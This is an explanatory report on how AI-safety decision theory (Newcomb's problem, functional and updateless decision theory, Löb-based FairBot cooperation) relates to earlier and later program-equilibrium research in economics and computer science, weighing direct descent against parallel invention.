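# How AI-safety decision theory influenced cooperative AI and machine learning

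## The decision problems and the research programme behind them

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its options will lead to. From about 2008, a small group of researchers worried about the safety of advanced AI began studying choices in which something in the agent's surroundings depends on a prediction, a copy or an analysis of how that agent decides. They worked on online forums and at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California. This report calls their work AI-safety decision theory. Game theorists, researchers on cooperation between AI systems and machine-learning researchers have since worked on similar-looking problems. Judging how much the later research owes to AI-safety decision theory requires some familiarity with two thought experiments, the rival rules for choosing in them,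 and what the AI-safety researchers added.

### Newcomb's problem

An agent faces two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expected one-boxing, or left it empty if she expected two-boxing. The agent knows all of this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the physicist William Newcomb formulated the puzzle and the philosopher Robert Nozick presented it to decision theorists in 1969.

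| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead in either column, so it dominates one-boxing. An option dominates another if it does at least as well in every state of the world and better in some, and it seems foolish to pick a dominated option. But it also seems foolish to pass up the option with the higher expected utility, the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. These two principles conflict in Nozick's example, because if the predictor is right 99% of the time, one-boxers average $990,000 and two-boxers $11,000.

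Under all the main decision theories, an agent should maximise expected utility. For an act *a*, that is the sum of P(*o* if *a*) × U(*o*) over the possible outcomes *o*. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) explain in *Functional Decision Theory* that the theories differ over what "if" means.

Causal decision theory (CDT) evaluates an act only by what it causes. Let *p* be the probability that the opaque box is full. The agent's choice cannot change *p*, so one-boxing is worth 1,000,000*p* dollars and two-boxing is worth 1,000,000*p* + 1,000. A CDT agent therefore takes both boxes whatever *p* is. A good predictor expects this and leaves the opaque box empty, so the agent usually gets $1,000.

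In evidential decision theory (EDT), the "if" means ordinary conditional probability, and the agent picks the act that would be the best news. Learning that it has taken one box would be better news than learning that it has taken both, since the box is then 99% likely to be full, so the agent one-boxes. With these sums of money, EDT favours one-boxing whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%, provided the accuracy is the same for both choices.

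Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares defend, also leads to one-boxing, but for a different reason. An FDT agent treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function that may run in more than one place. Two working calculators give the same answer to the same sum, though neither affects the other. A predictor with an accurate model of the agent is like the second calculator. So the agent compares a world in which the function outputs "one box" with a world in which it outputs "both boxes", and the prediction changes along with the act. The expected values are again $990,000 and $11,000.

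EDT and FDT agree here, but they differ when an act is a symptom of a condition that does not depend on any prediction of the act. In the smoking lesion problem, an imaginary lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. A simple EDT agent abstains because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. CDT and FDT agents smoke because how they decide has no effect on whether they have the lesion. Defenders of EDT reply, as Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge, that some versions of the theory lead the agent to smoke, though those versions also lead it to two-box in Newcomb's problem.

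Updateless decision theory (UDT) is FDT's older and closer relative. Wei Dai first described it in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). A UDT agent picks a whole policy, a rule that assigns an action to every observation it might make, and judges the policy by the beliefs it held before observing anything. In counterfactual mugging, one of Dai's examples, an agent holds $100 and a coin is tossed. On heads, someone asks the agent for the $100. On tails, the agent receives $10,000, but only if a predictor judges that it would have paid on heads. With a perfect predictor, the policy of paying is worth (0 + 10,100)/2 = $5,050 on average, and the policy of refusing is worth $100. Once the coin has landed heads, though, paying just loses $100, so CDT and EDT agents refuse, even though, as LessWrong's *updateless decision theory* notes, they would have seen the value of agreeing if asked beforehand.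 A UDT agent pays because it still judges the policy by its beliefs from before the toss.

The preferred version of FDT also chooses among policies, and Bensinger says in the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* that the name originally meant roughly "UDT-ish approaches to decision theory". FDT and UDT can be treated together for most purposes. In both, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure, or its policy, wherever someone runs or predicts it.

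### The twin prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without communicating. Throughout, each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect; if only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. Each table cell lists the agent's payoff first.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
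| Agent defects | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Defection dominates because it yields 2 rather than 1 against a cooperator, and 0 rather than −1 against a defector. Mutual defection is also the only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing their own choice alone. A player who switches to cooperation while the other still defects drops from 0 to −1. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could defect and move from 1 to 2. The dilemma is that seemingly sound reasoning by each player leaves both with 0 when both could have had 1.

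Now suppose that the other player is a copy of the agent, or a psychological twin who reasons in exactly the same way, and that both know it. The game is played once. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, work through this case with payoffs one unit higher, which doesn't change any agent's choice. On the scale above, a CDT agent assigns some fixed probability *p* to the twin's cooperating, so cooperation is worth 2*p* − 1 and defection 2*p*. Defection is worth 1 more whatever *p* is, so both twins defect and get 0. An EDT agent treats its own choice as conclusive evidence of the twin's, so it expects 1 from cooperating and 0 from defecting, and it cooperates. An FDT or UDT agent also cooperates, because it reasons that a single procedure determines both moves. These agents cooperate even though each cares only about its own payoff.

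The twin prisoner's dilemma has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, with the twin in the predictor's place. The philosophers Allan Gibbard, William Harper and David Lewis had pointed this out by the end of the 1970s. Because both problems came from philosophy, a machine-learning paper that opens with Newcomb's problem may have taken it directly from there, without any influence from AI-safety researchers.

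Cooperation between twins also depends on how alike they are. If the other player makes the same choice as the agent with probability *r*, an EDT or FDT agent's expected payoff is 2*r* − 1 from cooperating and 2 − 2*r* from defecting. Cooperation is better only when *r* is above 0.75. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) gives the example of two agents whose decisions match 80% of the time. With the payoffs above, the expected payoff is then 0.6 from cooperating and 0.4 from defecting. At 70%, these values are reversed. An FDT agent defects against a player whose choice does not depend on the same decision function, such as a CDT agent.

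### Choosing an act and writing a program

Defenders of two-boxing know that two-boxers end up poorer, but they usually answer that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. Many also distinguish the act from the disposition. They say it may be rational to make oneself a one-boxer in advance, but still irrational to leave $1,000 behind once the boxes are in place. Yudkowsky and Soares respond that the predictor rewards an action, regardless of the reasoning behind it, and that any agent can take that action.

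The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, calls FDT's advice in several of these cases "insane". He allows that it is a separate question which rule an engineer should build into an agent that is to do well over its lifetime. He argues that the answer depends on the environment and on how one measures success, and that FDT need not be the best choice. The engineer could also keep the decision rule and change what the agent wants. If each twin valued the other's payoff as much as its own, cooperating would be worth 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, while defecting would be worth 1 and 0 respectively. Cooperation would then be the dominant act, so a CDT agent would choose it.

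A CDT agent's answer to the engineer's question can depend on when it is able to rewrite its code. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a CDT agent that is about to be copied and will then play against the copy. If it can rewrite itself before the copying, it becomes a cooperator, because the change causes both players to cooperate and raises its payoff from 0 to 1. If it can do so only after the copying, it leaves its code alone, because changing one copy no longer affects the other. Much of the later work, especially on games between programs, starts before the code is written. Researchers can study that situation without taking a side on Newcomb's problem.

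### What the AI-safety researchers asked

Philosophers had mostly used these cases to test principles of rational choice for a person. AI-safety decision theory replaced the person with a program. Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, with access to its own source code *S* and to an input *X* that contains all its memories and observations. The output it returns affects every program that calls *S*, or a logically equivalent routine, on that input, because each of those programs receives the same output and continues accordingly. On this view, copies and predictors are no longer exotic, because they are further places where the same computation occurs.

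The assumption is less far-fetched for software than for people. Soares and Fallenstein point out that programmers know their system's inner workings, and might predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate with them. They also describe a hostile case, in which a researcher who has obtained an agent's source code can release a virus that will cost him and the agent at least $150 million each unless the agent pays him $100 million. He releases it only if he is quite sure that the agent will pay. Once the virus is out, a CDT agent pays, because $100 million is the smaller loss. The researcher can work this out from the code, so he releases the virus. He would not have threatened an agent whose code leads it to refuse. A CDT agent also cannot be relied on to fix this fault in itself. If the researcher holds a copy of its original code, the agent regards that copy's behaviour as causally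 separate from its own, and sees no gain in changing.

The AI-safety researchers list precedents for parts of this work. David Gauthier argued in 1994 for choosing among whole policies. Wolfgang Spohn independently proposed treating the output of the decision process as the thing to vary, and Christopher Meacham proposed a procedure similar to Dai's.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) is the programme's fullest statement of its aims. Demski and Garrabrant argue that standard models of rational choice treat the agent like someone playing a video game, who sits outside the game's world and acts on it through a controller. A robot in the real world, by contrast, is made of the same stuff as its environment, is smaller than that environment, and may share it with copies of itself. They leave open whether one of two robots with the same code and experiences should deliberate as though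 it controlled both. They suggest that exact copies might count as fully under an agent's "logical control", with control falling off sharply as similarity declines, but they also ask how that would work.

The underlying difficulty is how an agent can reason about what would have happened if it had acted differently. Their example is a choice that should be trivial, between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. An agent that knows its own code may know that it will take the $10. The probability that it takes the $5 is then zero, so calculating the expected value of taking the $5 by conditional probability requires dividing zero by zero.

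An agent that reasons by proof can get stuck or, worse, take $5 when it could have taken $10. Suppose it searches for a proof of some statement of the form "if I take the 5 I get *x*, and if I take the 10 I get *y*", where *x* is larger than *y*. If it finds one, it takes the $5; otherwise it takes the $10. Consider the statement "if I take the 5 I get 5, and if I take the 10 I get 0". If there were a proof of it, the agent would find the proof and take the $5. The first half of the statement would then be true, and so would the second half, because in logic a conditional is true whenever its "if" clause is false. The agent can therefore prove that if the statement is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, an agent that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself. So the proof exists, and an agent with enough time to search finds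 it and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant show that an obvious remedy, making the agent try every action now and then and learn from the results, goes wrong when somebody can predict the agent. For example, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. The agent may suffer no consequences for a rare, random theft, because the interviewer could not foresee it or excuses it as a one-off, but it will not be hired if it is consistently willing to steal. The agent therefore learns from its random trials what happens when it steals unpredictably, when it needs to learn what happens if it is predictably willing to steal.

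FDT still faces the difficulty, because an FDT agent has to imagine its decision function returning an output that it mathematically cannot return. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the agent already has a correct map of what depends on the function's output, and they describe drawing such a map as perhaps the largest open problem in their theory. Schwarz raises the same point as an objection, since there is no good account of how to suppose something mathematically impossible.

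Demski and Garrabrant offered all this as an "intellectual puzzle". They hoped that better basic concepts would help future developers understand what they build. They did not predict that real systems would fail because they handled counterfactuals badly, and they did not propose a design for agents that cooperate. Later work influenced by the programme therefore probably borrows its problems, definitions and proofs more often than its designs.

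Four lines of later work deal with similar questions. In open-source games, also called program games, each player submits a program that can read the other players' programs before it acts. Some of these programs, called modal agents, base their moves on what they can prove about an opponent. Research agendas on cooperation and conflict between AI systems cover threats, commitments and the disclosure of an agent's inner workings. Researchers also study what happens when a system trained by trial and error is placed in an environment that responds to its policy, as the interviewer responds to the guard's. In the newest line, researchers give language models Newcomb-like problems to see whether the models can reason about them correctly and which theory their answers fit.

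## Three accounts of the influence, and how to test them

Researchers who work on open-source games and on cooperation between AI systems trace their subject to the AI-safety forums, to economics or, in a few cases, to both. Their statements support three accounts of what AI-safety decision theory contributed. The first is that later work descends from it. The second is that other researchers reached the same ideas without it. The third is that it mainly passed on people, money and a sense of which questions matter. Most of the first-hand testimony concerns open-source games.

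### Descent

If this account is right, AI-safety researchers posed the problems and proved the first results, and later papers extend them. The best evidence comes from work on programs that cooperate by proof. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies the one-shot prisoner's dilemma as an open-source game. Its program FairBot cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. When two FairBots play, each one's choice depends on the other's, but by Löb's theorem both find a proof and cooperate, even if different people wrote them in different programming languages.

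Barasz and colleagues say that alternatives to CDT and EDT inspired their work, and they credit the result about two FairBots to an unpublished draft by Vladimir Slepnev, a Google engineer. Patrick LaVictoire, one of the six authors, announced the paper on the forum LessWrong in 2013. He wrote that it came out of a MIRI workshop that April and had its "genesis" in ideas about decision theory from the forum. MIRI's *Robust Cooperation* (2014), a history that draws on conversations with many of the contributors, begins in December 2011, when Slepnev posted a model of UDT that he had developed with Vladimir Nesov, a computer science student. MIRI presents the paper as one of the clearer cases of theoretical progress from research on "Friendly AI", its name at the time for safe and beneficial AI. These accounts agree, although they all come from insiders and MIRI had an interest in showing that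 its research produced results.

The chain continues outside the original group. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) take the setting from two academic papers, one by Moshe Tennenholtz and one by Adam Kalai and colleagues. They credit LaVictoire and colleagues with proposing that programs use Löb's theorem to reason about each other. They then study programs that can search only for proofs up to a fixed length, and list ten open problems. One of their programs defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and another cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) answered the open question of what happens when these two meet, in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. Nobody on that team had written any of the earlier papers,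 so a problem and a method passed from a forum to new researchers more than a decade later.

### Parallel invention

The open-source setting is older than the forums. Caspar Oesterheld, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, has written several papers on such games. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, an episode of Filan's podcast on AI safety (2026), he says he thinks that someone first proposed the setting in about 1984 and that others reinvented it about three times. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) lists McAfee in 1984, Howard in 1988, Rubinstein in 1998 and Tennenholtz in 2004. All four arrived at the same program, which cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, each gets 1. A player who submits anything else against it gets at most 0, because it defects.

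People on LessWrong had also found this program, independently of the academic work. The 2012 post *AI cooperation is already studied in academia as “program equilibrium”* reports that its author had searched the literature with the wrong keywords, and that LaVictoire had also searched at the author's request. Both missed Tennenholtz's paper, which the author later found by accident. The author believed that academics had not yet discovered cooperation through Löb's theorem, but added, "I might easily be wrong about that."

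One can also reach the academic version without asking how a rational agent should choose. Filan points out in the interview that the code-matching program just compares two strings of text and follows its instructions, without calculating expected utilities. Oesterheld does not know whether the early authors were thinking of "superrationality", Douglas Hofstadter's idea that rational players who know they think alike should cooperate. He says taking the designer's viewpoint makes the question less philosophical, but he considers its relation to the program's own viewpoint unsettled.

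Vincent Conitzer, who directs the laboratory at Carnegie Mellon where Oesterheld works, came to these questions from academic research. The University of Oxford describes him as known mainly for work that combines AI with game theory and the design of collective decisions, and mentions his interest in the Sleeping Beauty problem, a puzzle about what to believe when one cannot tell which of several identical awakenings one is in. In a profile for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, Conitzer writes that research from philosophy and game theory is "a good starting point" for designing AI agents that avoid such tragedies. But he and Oesterheld complain that the philosophical literature on decision theory gives little guidance on how to build an agent that follows EDT.

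Parallel invention explains the setting and the code-matching program well, but it explains much less of the work that followed. Code-matching is fragile because one extra space in either program turns cooperation into defection. Oesterheld names Barasz and colleagues as the first to fix this with proofs.

### Transmission by people

This account is an interpretation of the record, since no participant states it in full. It tries to explain why a few people kept working on a setting that most game theorists ignored, which the other two accounts do not explain. Oesterheld says that game theorists find the setting strange because humans cannot read each other's source code. He considers it important because he belongs to a community that worries about a future in which AI systems make many decisions. A shared worry like this can influence what people research for years, even if nobody reuses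 a theorem.

Filan places the work in both the cooperative AI tradition and that of agent foundations, the study of what an agent is and how it should reason, and he regards the two as related. He remembers a few years in Berkeley when "every couple weeks somebody would explain Löb's theorem to you", and he suspects that people came to apply the theorem to cooperation because a different problem had kept it on their minds. In that problem, a program must build a successor that acts only on what it can prove. To trust the successor, the program must show that whatever the successor proves is true. By Löb's theorem, it can show this only for statements that it can already prove itself, so the successor is of little use. None of the authors has confirmed Filan's theory to him, and MIRI's history starts from Slepnev's post instead.

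There is also a record of funding, since Conitzer and Oesterheld thank two funders, the Cooperative AI Foundation and Polaris Ventures, for supporting their agenda. But a grant is compatible with any account of where the grantee's ideas came from. Transmission by people is hard to test because it fits almost any history in which people knew each other. It explains something the other accounts don't only where researchers or money moved between fields but theorems did not.

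### Five tests

Dates rule out some claims of descent. McAfee's 1984 program could not have drawn on research that began around 2008. But an early date does not show that later authors knew the work, as the two failed searches on LessWrong demonstrate. Claims of descent also depend on what counts as the idea. Barasz and colleagues note that in the 1980s Ken Binmore imagined players exchanging their programs, encoded as numbers. He rejected cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma as irrational, however, so he described the setting but did not reach the cooperative result. A result can also predate its publication, as when Slepnev proved the FairBot result in a draft before it appeared in the 2014 paper.

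Citations show which works authors want readers to connect with their own. The 2012 post shows that LessWrong contributors came up with the code-matching program before they read the academic papers, but Barasz and colleagues open with Hofstadter, Binmore and Tennenholtz, which makes their paper look like a continuation of academic game theory. Citations also tend to credit recent and formally published work. Duclaux and colleagues say that Tennenholtz first introduced the setting, although McAfee had done so twenty years earlier. They also say that Critch and colleagues introduced the program that defects unless it proves cooperation, although Barasz and colleagues had already described the same design in a remark, under the name FiniteFairBot. Counting citations would miss Slepnev's draft altogether.

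Some citations are also courtesies. Conitzer and Oesterheld cite a paper on FDT by Levinstein and Soares in a list of alternatives to CDT and EDT, but don't build on it. They have a more substantial reason to cite Demski and Garrabrant, because research on program equilibrium assumes that the designers are rational and leaves open how the program itself should learn or reason, which is the question *Embedded Agency* addresses.

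Shared authors can suggest influence where citations are missing, because people remember work they do not cite. Yudkowsky and Fallenstein wrote about decision theory for MIRI and co-wrote the FairBot paper, and Critch worked at MIRI before he wrote with Dennis and Russell. But authors who change fields also pick up the problems and methods of the new one. Oesterheld has written a good deal on cooperation between copies, and his *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) is hosted by the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how advanced AI might cause suffering on a large scale. Both facts suggest a link to AI safety. Yet the paper begins from Tennenholtz's framework, which comes from academic game theory, and Oesterheld explains the paper's central idea to Filan by comparison with tit for tat, the strategy of copying an opponent's last move in a repeated game.

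Reuse of a problem, definition, construction or proof is the strongest of the five tests. Duclaux and colleagues could not have settled that open question if Critch and colleagues had not posed it. The test fails when the construction is so simple that anyone working on the problem would find it, as happened with the code-matching program. It can also fail when two groups draw on a common source, such as Löb's theorem. However, Oesterheld calls the theorem relatively obscure and does not know how anyone thought of applying it to cooperation. A later paper that uses Löb's theorem to get cooperation is therefore much better evidence of contact than one that does so by comparing source code.

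The hardest question is whether the later work would have existed without the AI-safety researchers. Open-source games were invented more than once, so someone would very likely have studied them anyway. There is less evidence that someone else would have developed cooperation by proof. Barasz and colleagues know of one earlier attempt at more flexible cooperation, by van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, who looked for sets of strategies that are consistent with each other. In many interesting cases there are several such sets or none, so the method does not tell a program what to do. Still, others evidently wanted more flexible cooperation, and might have found the proof-based approach later.

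Participants are poor judges of whether others would have done the same work without them. In an October 2013 conversation about MIRI's strategy, published by Open Philanthropy, one speaker attributes the turn to technical research partly to the belief that "no one else will" do it. The remark concerns AI safety research in general, but a year earlier the LessWrong author had learned that academics had been publishing on a supposedly new idea for years. Even if others would have got there anyway, the AI-safety work could still have affected when they did.

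### Direct descent, parallel invention and borrowed vocabulary

The tests give three labels for the relation between a later work and AI-safety decision theory.

| Test | Direct descent | Parallel invention | Borrowed vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which came first | The AI-safety work | Either | The AI-safety terms |
| Who cites whom | The later authors cite the AI-safety work, or say that they knew it | The authors cite other sources, or found the AI-safety work afterwards | Citations serve as motivation or courtesy |
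| Shared authors | Common, but not required | None needed | None needed |
| Reuse | The later work needs a problem, definition, construction or proof from the AI-safety work | The authors reached a similar idea by another route | Only the words recur, and the results stand without them |
| Existence anyway | Unlikely in that form or at that time | Likely | Likely |

The reuse test carries the most weight when the tests disagree. A work that passes it counts as direct descent even if it cites only an intermediate paper, as long as the reused part did not come from an older source outside AI safety. Terms from philosophy, such as "Newcomb's problem", do not count as borrowed vocabulary.

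Transmission by people has no column in the table because it can accompany any of the three labels. A funder who cares about AI safety may pay for a direct extension of the FairBot paper or for a game theorist's independent project. The game theorist's ideas are still a parallel invention, even though the project might not exist without the money.

Many works need more than one label, so it helps to judge the setting, the technical method and the motive separately. The paper by Critch and colleagues uses a setting that academics invented first, which McAfee described in 1984, and a method from AI-safety decision theory. The work is motivated by both the governance of AI and the design of human institutions, such as companies that can read each other's bylaws. Calling the whole paper a descendant of AI-safety decision theory would give MIRI credit for the setting, but calling it an independent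 invention would leave out where its proofs came from.

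## Program equilibrium in economics and computer science before 2014

By 2010, economists and computer scientists had gone well beyond the code-matching program and worked out which outcomes programs of this kind can support in any two-player game. Their papers are the best evidence for parallel invention, and they left open the problem that the AI-safety researchers took up.

### A program that recognises itself

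In 1984, the economist R. P. McAfee circulated an unpublished paper, *Effective Computability in Economic Decisions*. Barasz and colleagues point out that the paper's code-matching program always gives an answer and never cooperates with a defector.

J. V. Howard's purpose in 1988 was more philosophical. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge report in *Program equilibrium* (2013) that he thought replacing people with programs often makes a philosophical problem clearer. Howard credited Robert Axelrod with the idea of letting programs play games. He wrote a BASIC program that prints "Same Program" when it receives an exact copy of itself and "Different Program" otherwise. He was partly inspired by biologists' suggestion that individuals may cooperate when they recognise a close relative.

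Howard also set out an argument that rational people should cooperate. A player can reason that the other player is much like him and faces the same situation, so the two will decide alike, just as "two good students given the same sum" will get the same answer. He should therefore cooperate. Barasz and colleagues trace this argument to Anatol Rapoport in the 1960s. It closely resembles the FDT argument for cooperating with a twin, including the comparison with arithmetic, and was in print twenty years before AI-safety decision theory began.

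Howard objected to his own program on the grounds that two players with the same code are effectively one individual, so they may not be playing a prisoner's dilemma. The objection is weaker if the players are the programmers, who remain separate people with separate payoffs.

In a 1998 book, the economist Ariel Rubinstein explained in words how to write a program that recognises itself, and discussed using it to model players with limited reasoning ability. Nakayama, an economist at Keio University, described Rubinstein's version in *Kinship-Recognition and Self-Sacrifice in Prisoners' Dilemma*, a paper dated December 1999.

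*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) was motivated by software that acts for people on the Internet, such as eBay's automatic bidders. In Tennenholtz's example, two programmers each decide whether to open their disk space to public use. Both prefer mutual sharing to no sharing, but each would most like to keep their own space private while the other shares. Tennenholtz's main idea, that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read and compare, comes from John von Neumann's 1945 report on the design of an early computer.

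This led him to the same code-matching program. Barasz and colleagues named it CliqueBot, because it cooperates only with a clique of exact copies.

It may seem impossible for a program to contain its own code, since the code would have to include a copy of itself, which would include another copy, and so on. Tennenholtz avoids the problem by having the computer supply both texts, and his programming language has a built-in term for "my program". In Howard's set-up a program receives only its opponent's code, so it has to reconstruct its own. An English instruction shows how this can work:

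Write the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

A program can reproduce its own source code in full by storing a template of the code, with a gap in it, as data and filling the gap with a copy of the template. It can then compare the result with the opponent's code.

Nakayama uses the second recursion theorem, a standard theorem about computation, to prove that such programs exist. Suppose every program has a number. Then for any computable function *f*(*e*, *x*), some program with number *e* returns *f*(*e*, *x*) on every input *x*. If *f* returns "cooperate" when *x* = *e* and "defect" otherwise, the program is CliqueBot.

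With the payoffs used throughout this report, a player whose opponent has submitted CliqueBot faces these prospects:

| Player submits | CliqueBot's move | Player's move | Player's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | Cooperate | Cooperate | 1 |
| A program that always defects | Defect | Defect | 0 |
| A program that always cooperates | Defect | Cooperate | −1 |
| CliqueBot with an extra space | Defect | Defect | 0 |

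CliqueBot defects against every other program, so a player facing CliqueBot cannot get more than the payoff of 1 that comes from submitting CliqueBot too. Two CliqueBots are therefore a program equilibrium. Duclaux and colleagues prove that any equilibrium of the original game in which players do not randomise is still an equilibrium when they submit programs, so two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium. The theory gives the programmers no basis for choosing between these pairs.

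### Which outcomes programs can support

Tennenholtz extended the result from the prisoner's dilemma to any finite game. His theorem relies on a player's minimax payoff, the lowest payoff to which the others can hold that player when the player responds as well as possible to what they do. With two players, player 1's minimax payoff is

*v*₁ = min over *s*₂ of max over *s*₁ of *u*₁(*s*₁, *s*₂),

where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the players' strategies, which may be random, and *u*₁ is player 1's expected payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma it is 0. The opponent can do no worse to a player than defect, and the player can then get 0 by defecting as well.

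A combination of payoffs is individually rational if it gives every player at least their minimax payoff. Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria can support exactly the individually rational payoffs that the players could produce by choosing their strategies independently.

The theorem allows some very unequal bargains. If player 1 cooperates with probability *p* and player 2 with probability *q*, player 1 expects 2*q* − *p* and player 2 expects 2*p* − *q*. The theorem allows any *p* and *q* that give both players at least 0. For example, player 1 could always cooperate while player 2 cooperates half the time. Player 1 then gets 0 on average and player 2 gets 1.5, but player 1 would not gain by breaking the arrangement.

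The program that enforces such a bargain is a longer CliqueBot. It stores every player's part in the agreed outcome and instructions for holding each player to their minimax payoff. If all the texts match, it looks up which player it is acting for and plays that player's part. If one player's text differs, the other programs punish that player. Economists already had "folk theorems" showing that players who meet repeatedly can support a similar range of outcomes by threatening to punish one another later, whereas Tennenholtz's programs punish within a single round.

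Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, replaced programs with a broader class of commitment devices, including contracts, price-matching advertisements and lawyers. In one example, each spouse in a divorce can hire a flexible lawyer, who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer, hire a tough lawyer, who never cooperates, or act without a lawyer. Hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse than the alternatives and is sometimes better, and if both spouses do so, their lawyers cooperate.

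Promises that refer to each other can be impossible to keep together. If two shops each advertise that they will undercut any competitor by $50, no pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. Kalai and colleagues therefore require each player's commitment device to respond to the other player's device, such as the text of an advertisement, rather than to the action that device selects. They also let either player refuse to commit, and the opponent's device then cannot react to what that player will do.

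Their theorem covers payoffs that Tennenholtz's does not, because it lets players correlate their moves. Suppose each of two players can fight or relinquish. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, the fighter gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both relinquish, each gets 0. When the players randomise independently and with the same probabilities, they do best by fighting five-eighths of the time, which gives each an average of 3.125. If a fair coin decided which player fights, each would average 5. Kalai and colleagues report the same two figures for a slightly more complicated version of this game.

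The players can toss the coin themselves, without an outside party. In a simplified version of the method, each device carries a number, 1 or 2, that its owner picks at random. Player 1 fights if the numbers match, and player 2 fights if they differ. As long as one player picks each number half the time, the odds stay even however the other player chooses. A player whose device names a different plan faces punishment and averages a payoff of at most 2. Kalai and colleagues proved that, for any finite two-player game, a single set of voluntary devices can support every individually rational payoff pair that the players could reach by correlating their moves.

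Tennenholtz had banned loops from his programs to ensure they would finish. In *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, Fortnow (2008) allowed any program but multiplied its payoff by δ*ᵗ*, where *t* is the number of steps it takes and δ is slightly less than 1. A program that never finishes gets nothing. In Fortnow's equilibria, a program that doesn't recognize its opponent's text runs that text, sees what move it makes and picks the most damaging reply. Because the punishment responds to an actual move, it can sometimes push a deviator below the minimax payoff. Fortnow thus used simulation a decade before Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium*, but only to punish deviators.

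He applied the same idea to a game with no ordinary equilibrium. Two players each name a whole number, and the larger number wins $100. If they tie, they split the money. Each of his programs names 1 if its text matches the other player's program. Otherwise, it runs that program and names a number one higher than its output. A player who deviates earns nothing, so the two players can each get nearly $50.

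### The extra space

CliqueBot is fragile. Howard noted in 1988 that adding spaces to a program would make it a player of a different "type". Oesterheld described another case to Filan. One programmer writes a program that cooperates if the two texts are equal and otherwise defects. Another writes a program that defects if the texts are different and otherwise cooperates. The programs follow the same policy, but because their texts differ, they defect against each other and both get 0.

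The other constructions have a similar weakness. Tennenholtz's general program and Fortnow's both check for a particular text. The devices in Kalai and colleagues' proof can differ in some respects, such as their random numbers, but they must name exactly the same plan.

Comparing programs by behaviour instead of text is difficult because, as van der Hoek and colleagues point out, no program can determine in every case whether two other programs are equivalent. Filan adds that the two wordings of CliqueBot behave differently, since each cooperates with its own text and defects against the other.

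Nakayama had tried to solve the problem by 1999. He thought it inefficient that a self-recognising program could not cooperate with a slightly different version of itself, so he designed programs that recognise a wider family of "kin". But somebody has to define the family in advance, and a program from one family cannot recognise members of another. Barasz and colleagues object similarly to giving CliqueBot a list of acceptable opponents, because a person then has to do all the reasoning about whom to trust.

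Van der Hoek and colleagues' method looks for mutually consistent strategies, but it does not always settle what a program does. If both programs cooperate exactly when the other does, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both consistent. If one program matches its opponent's move and the other does the opposite, no outcome is consistent. Van der Hoek and colleagues considered this natural, since an ordinary game can also have several equilibria. Barasz and colleagues later used proofs to settle what two such programs do. Others, including Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, have studied programs that run their opponents' code.

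Fragility is less of a problem for contracts. Kalai and colleagues imagine a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office who must sign the same contract for a sale to go through. There are many possible contracts, but the two can talk first and agree on one. Programmers who write complicated software independently, perhaps years apart, may not be able to agree on a program in this way. CliqueBot also meets game theory's usual standard, Nash equilibrium. Oesterheld recalls that when he and his co-authors presented their work at a conference, a game theorist found it strange that they had no formal definition of the robustness they wanted.

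### What these authors cited

Howard, McAfee, Rubinstein, Nakayama and Tennenholtz wrote too early to have borrowed from AI-safety decision theory. Fortnow, whose paper is from December 2008, cites no AI-safety work. Van der Hoek and colleagues also cite none. They submitted their paper in December 2010, a year before the forum post with which MIRI begins its history of cooperation by proof. Kalai and colleagues place their work in a line that runs from Thomas Schelling's writing on commitment, through the "metagames" that Nigel Howard (a different Howard) proposed in 1971, to Tennenholtz.

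Tennenholtz, Fortnow, and van der Hoek and colleagues do not cite Hofstadter on superrationality. Hofstadter wrote about it in the 1980s, so the dates do not show whether McAfee or J. V. Howard knew of it. Barasz and colleagues connect J. V. Howard's argument about similar players with Hofstadter, but they wrote a quarter of a century later.
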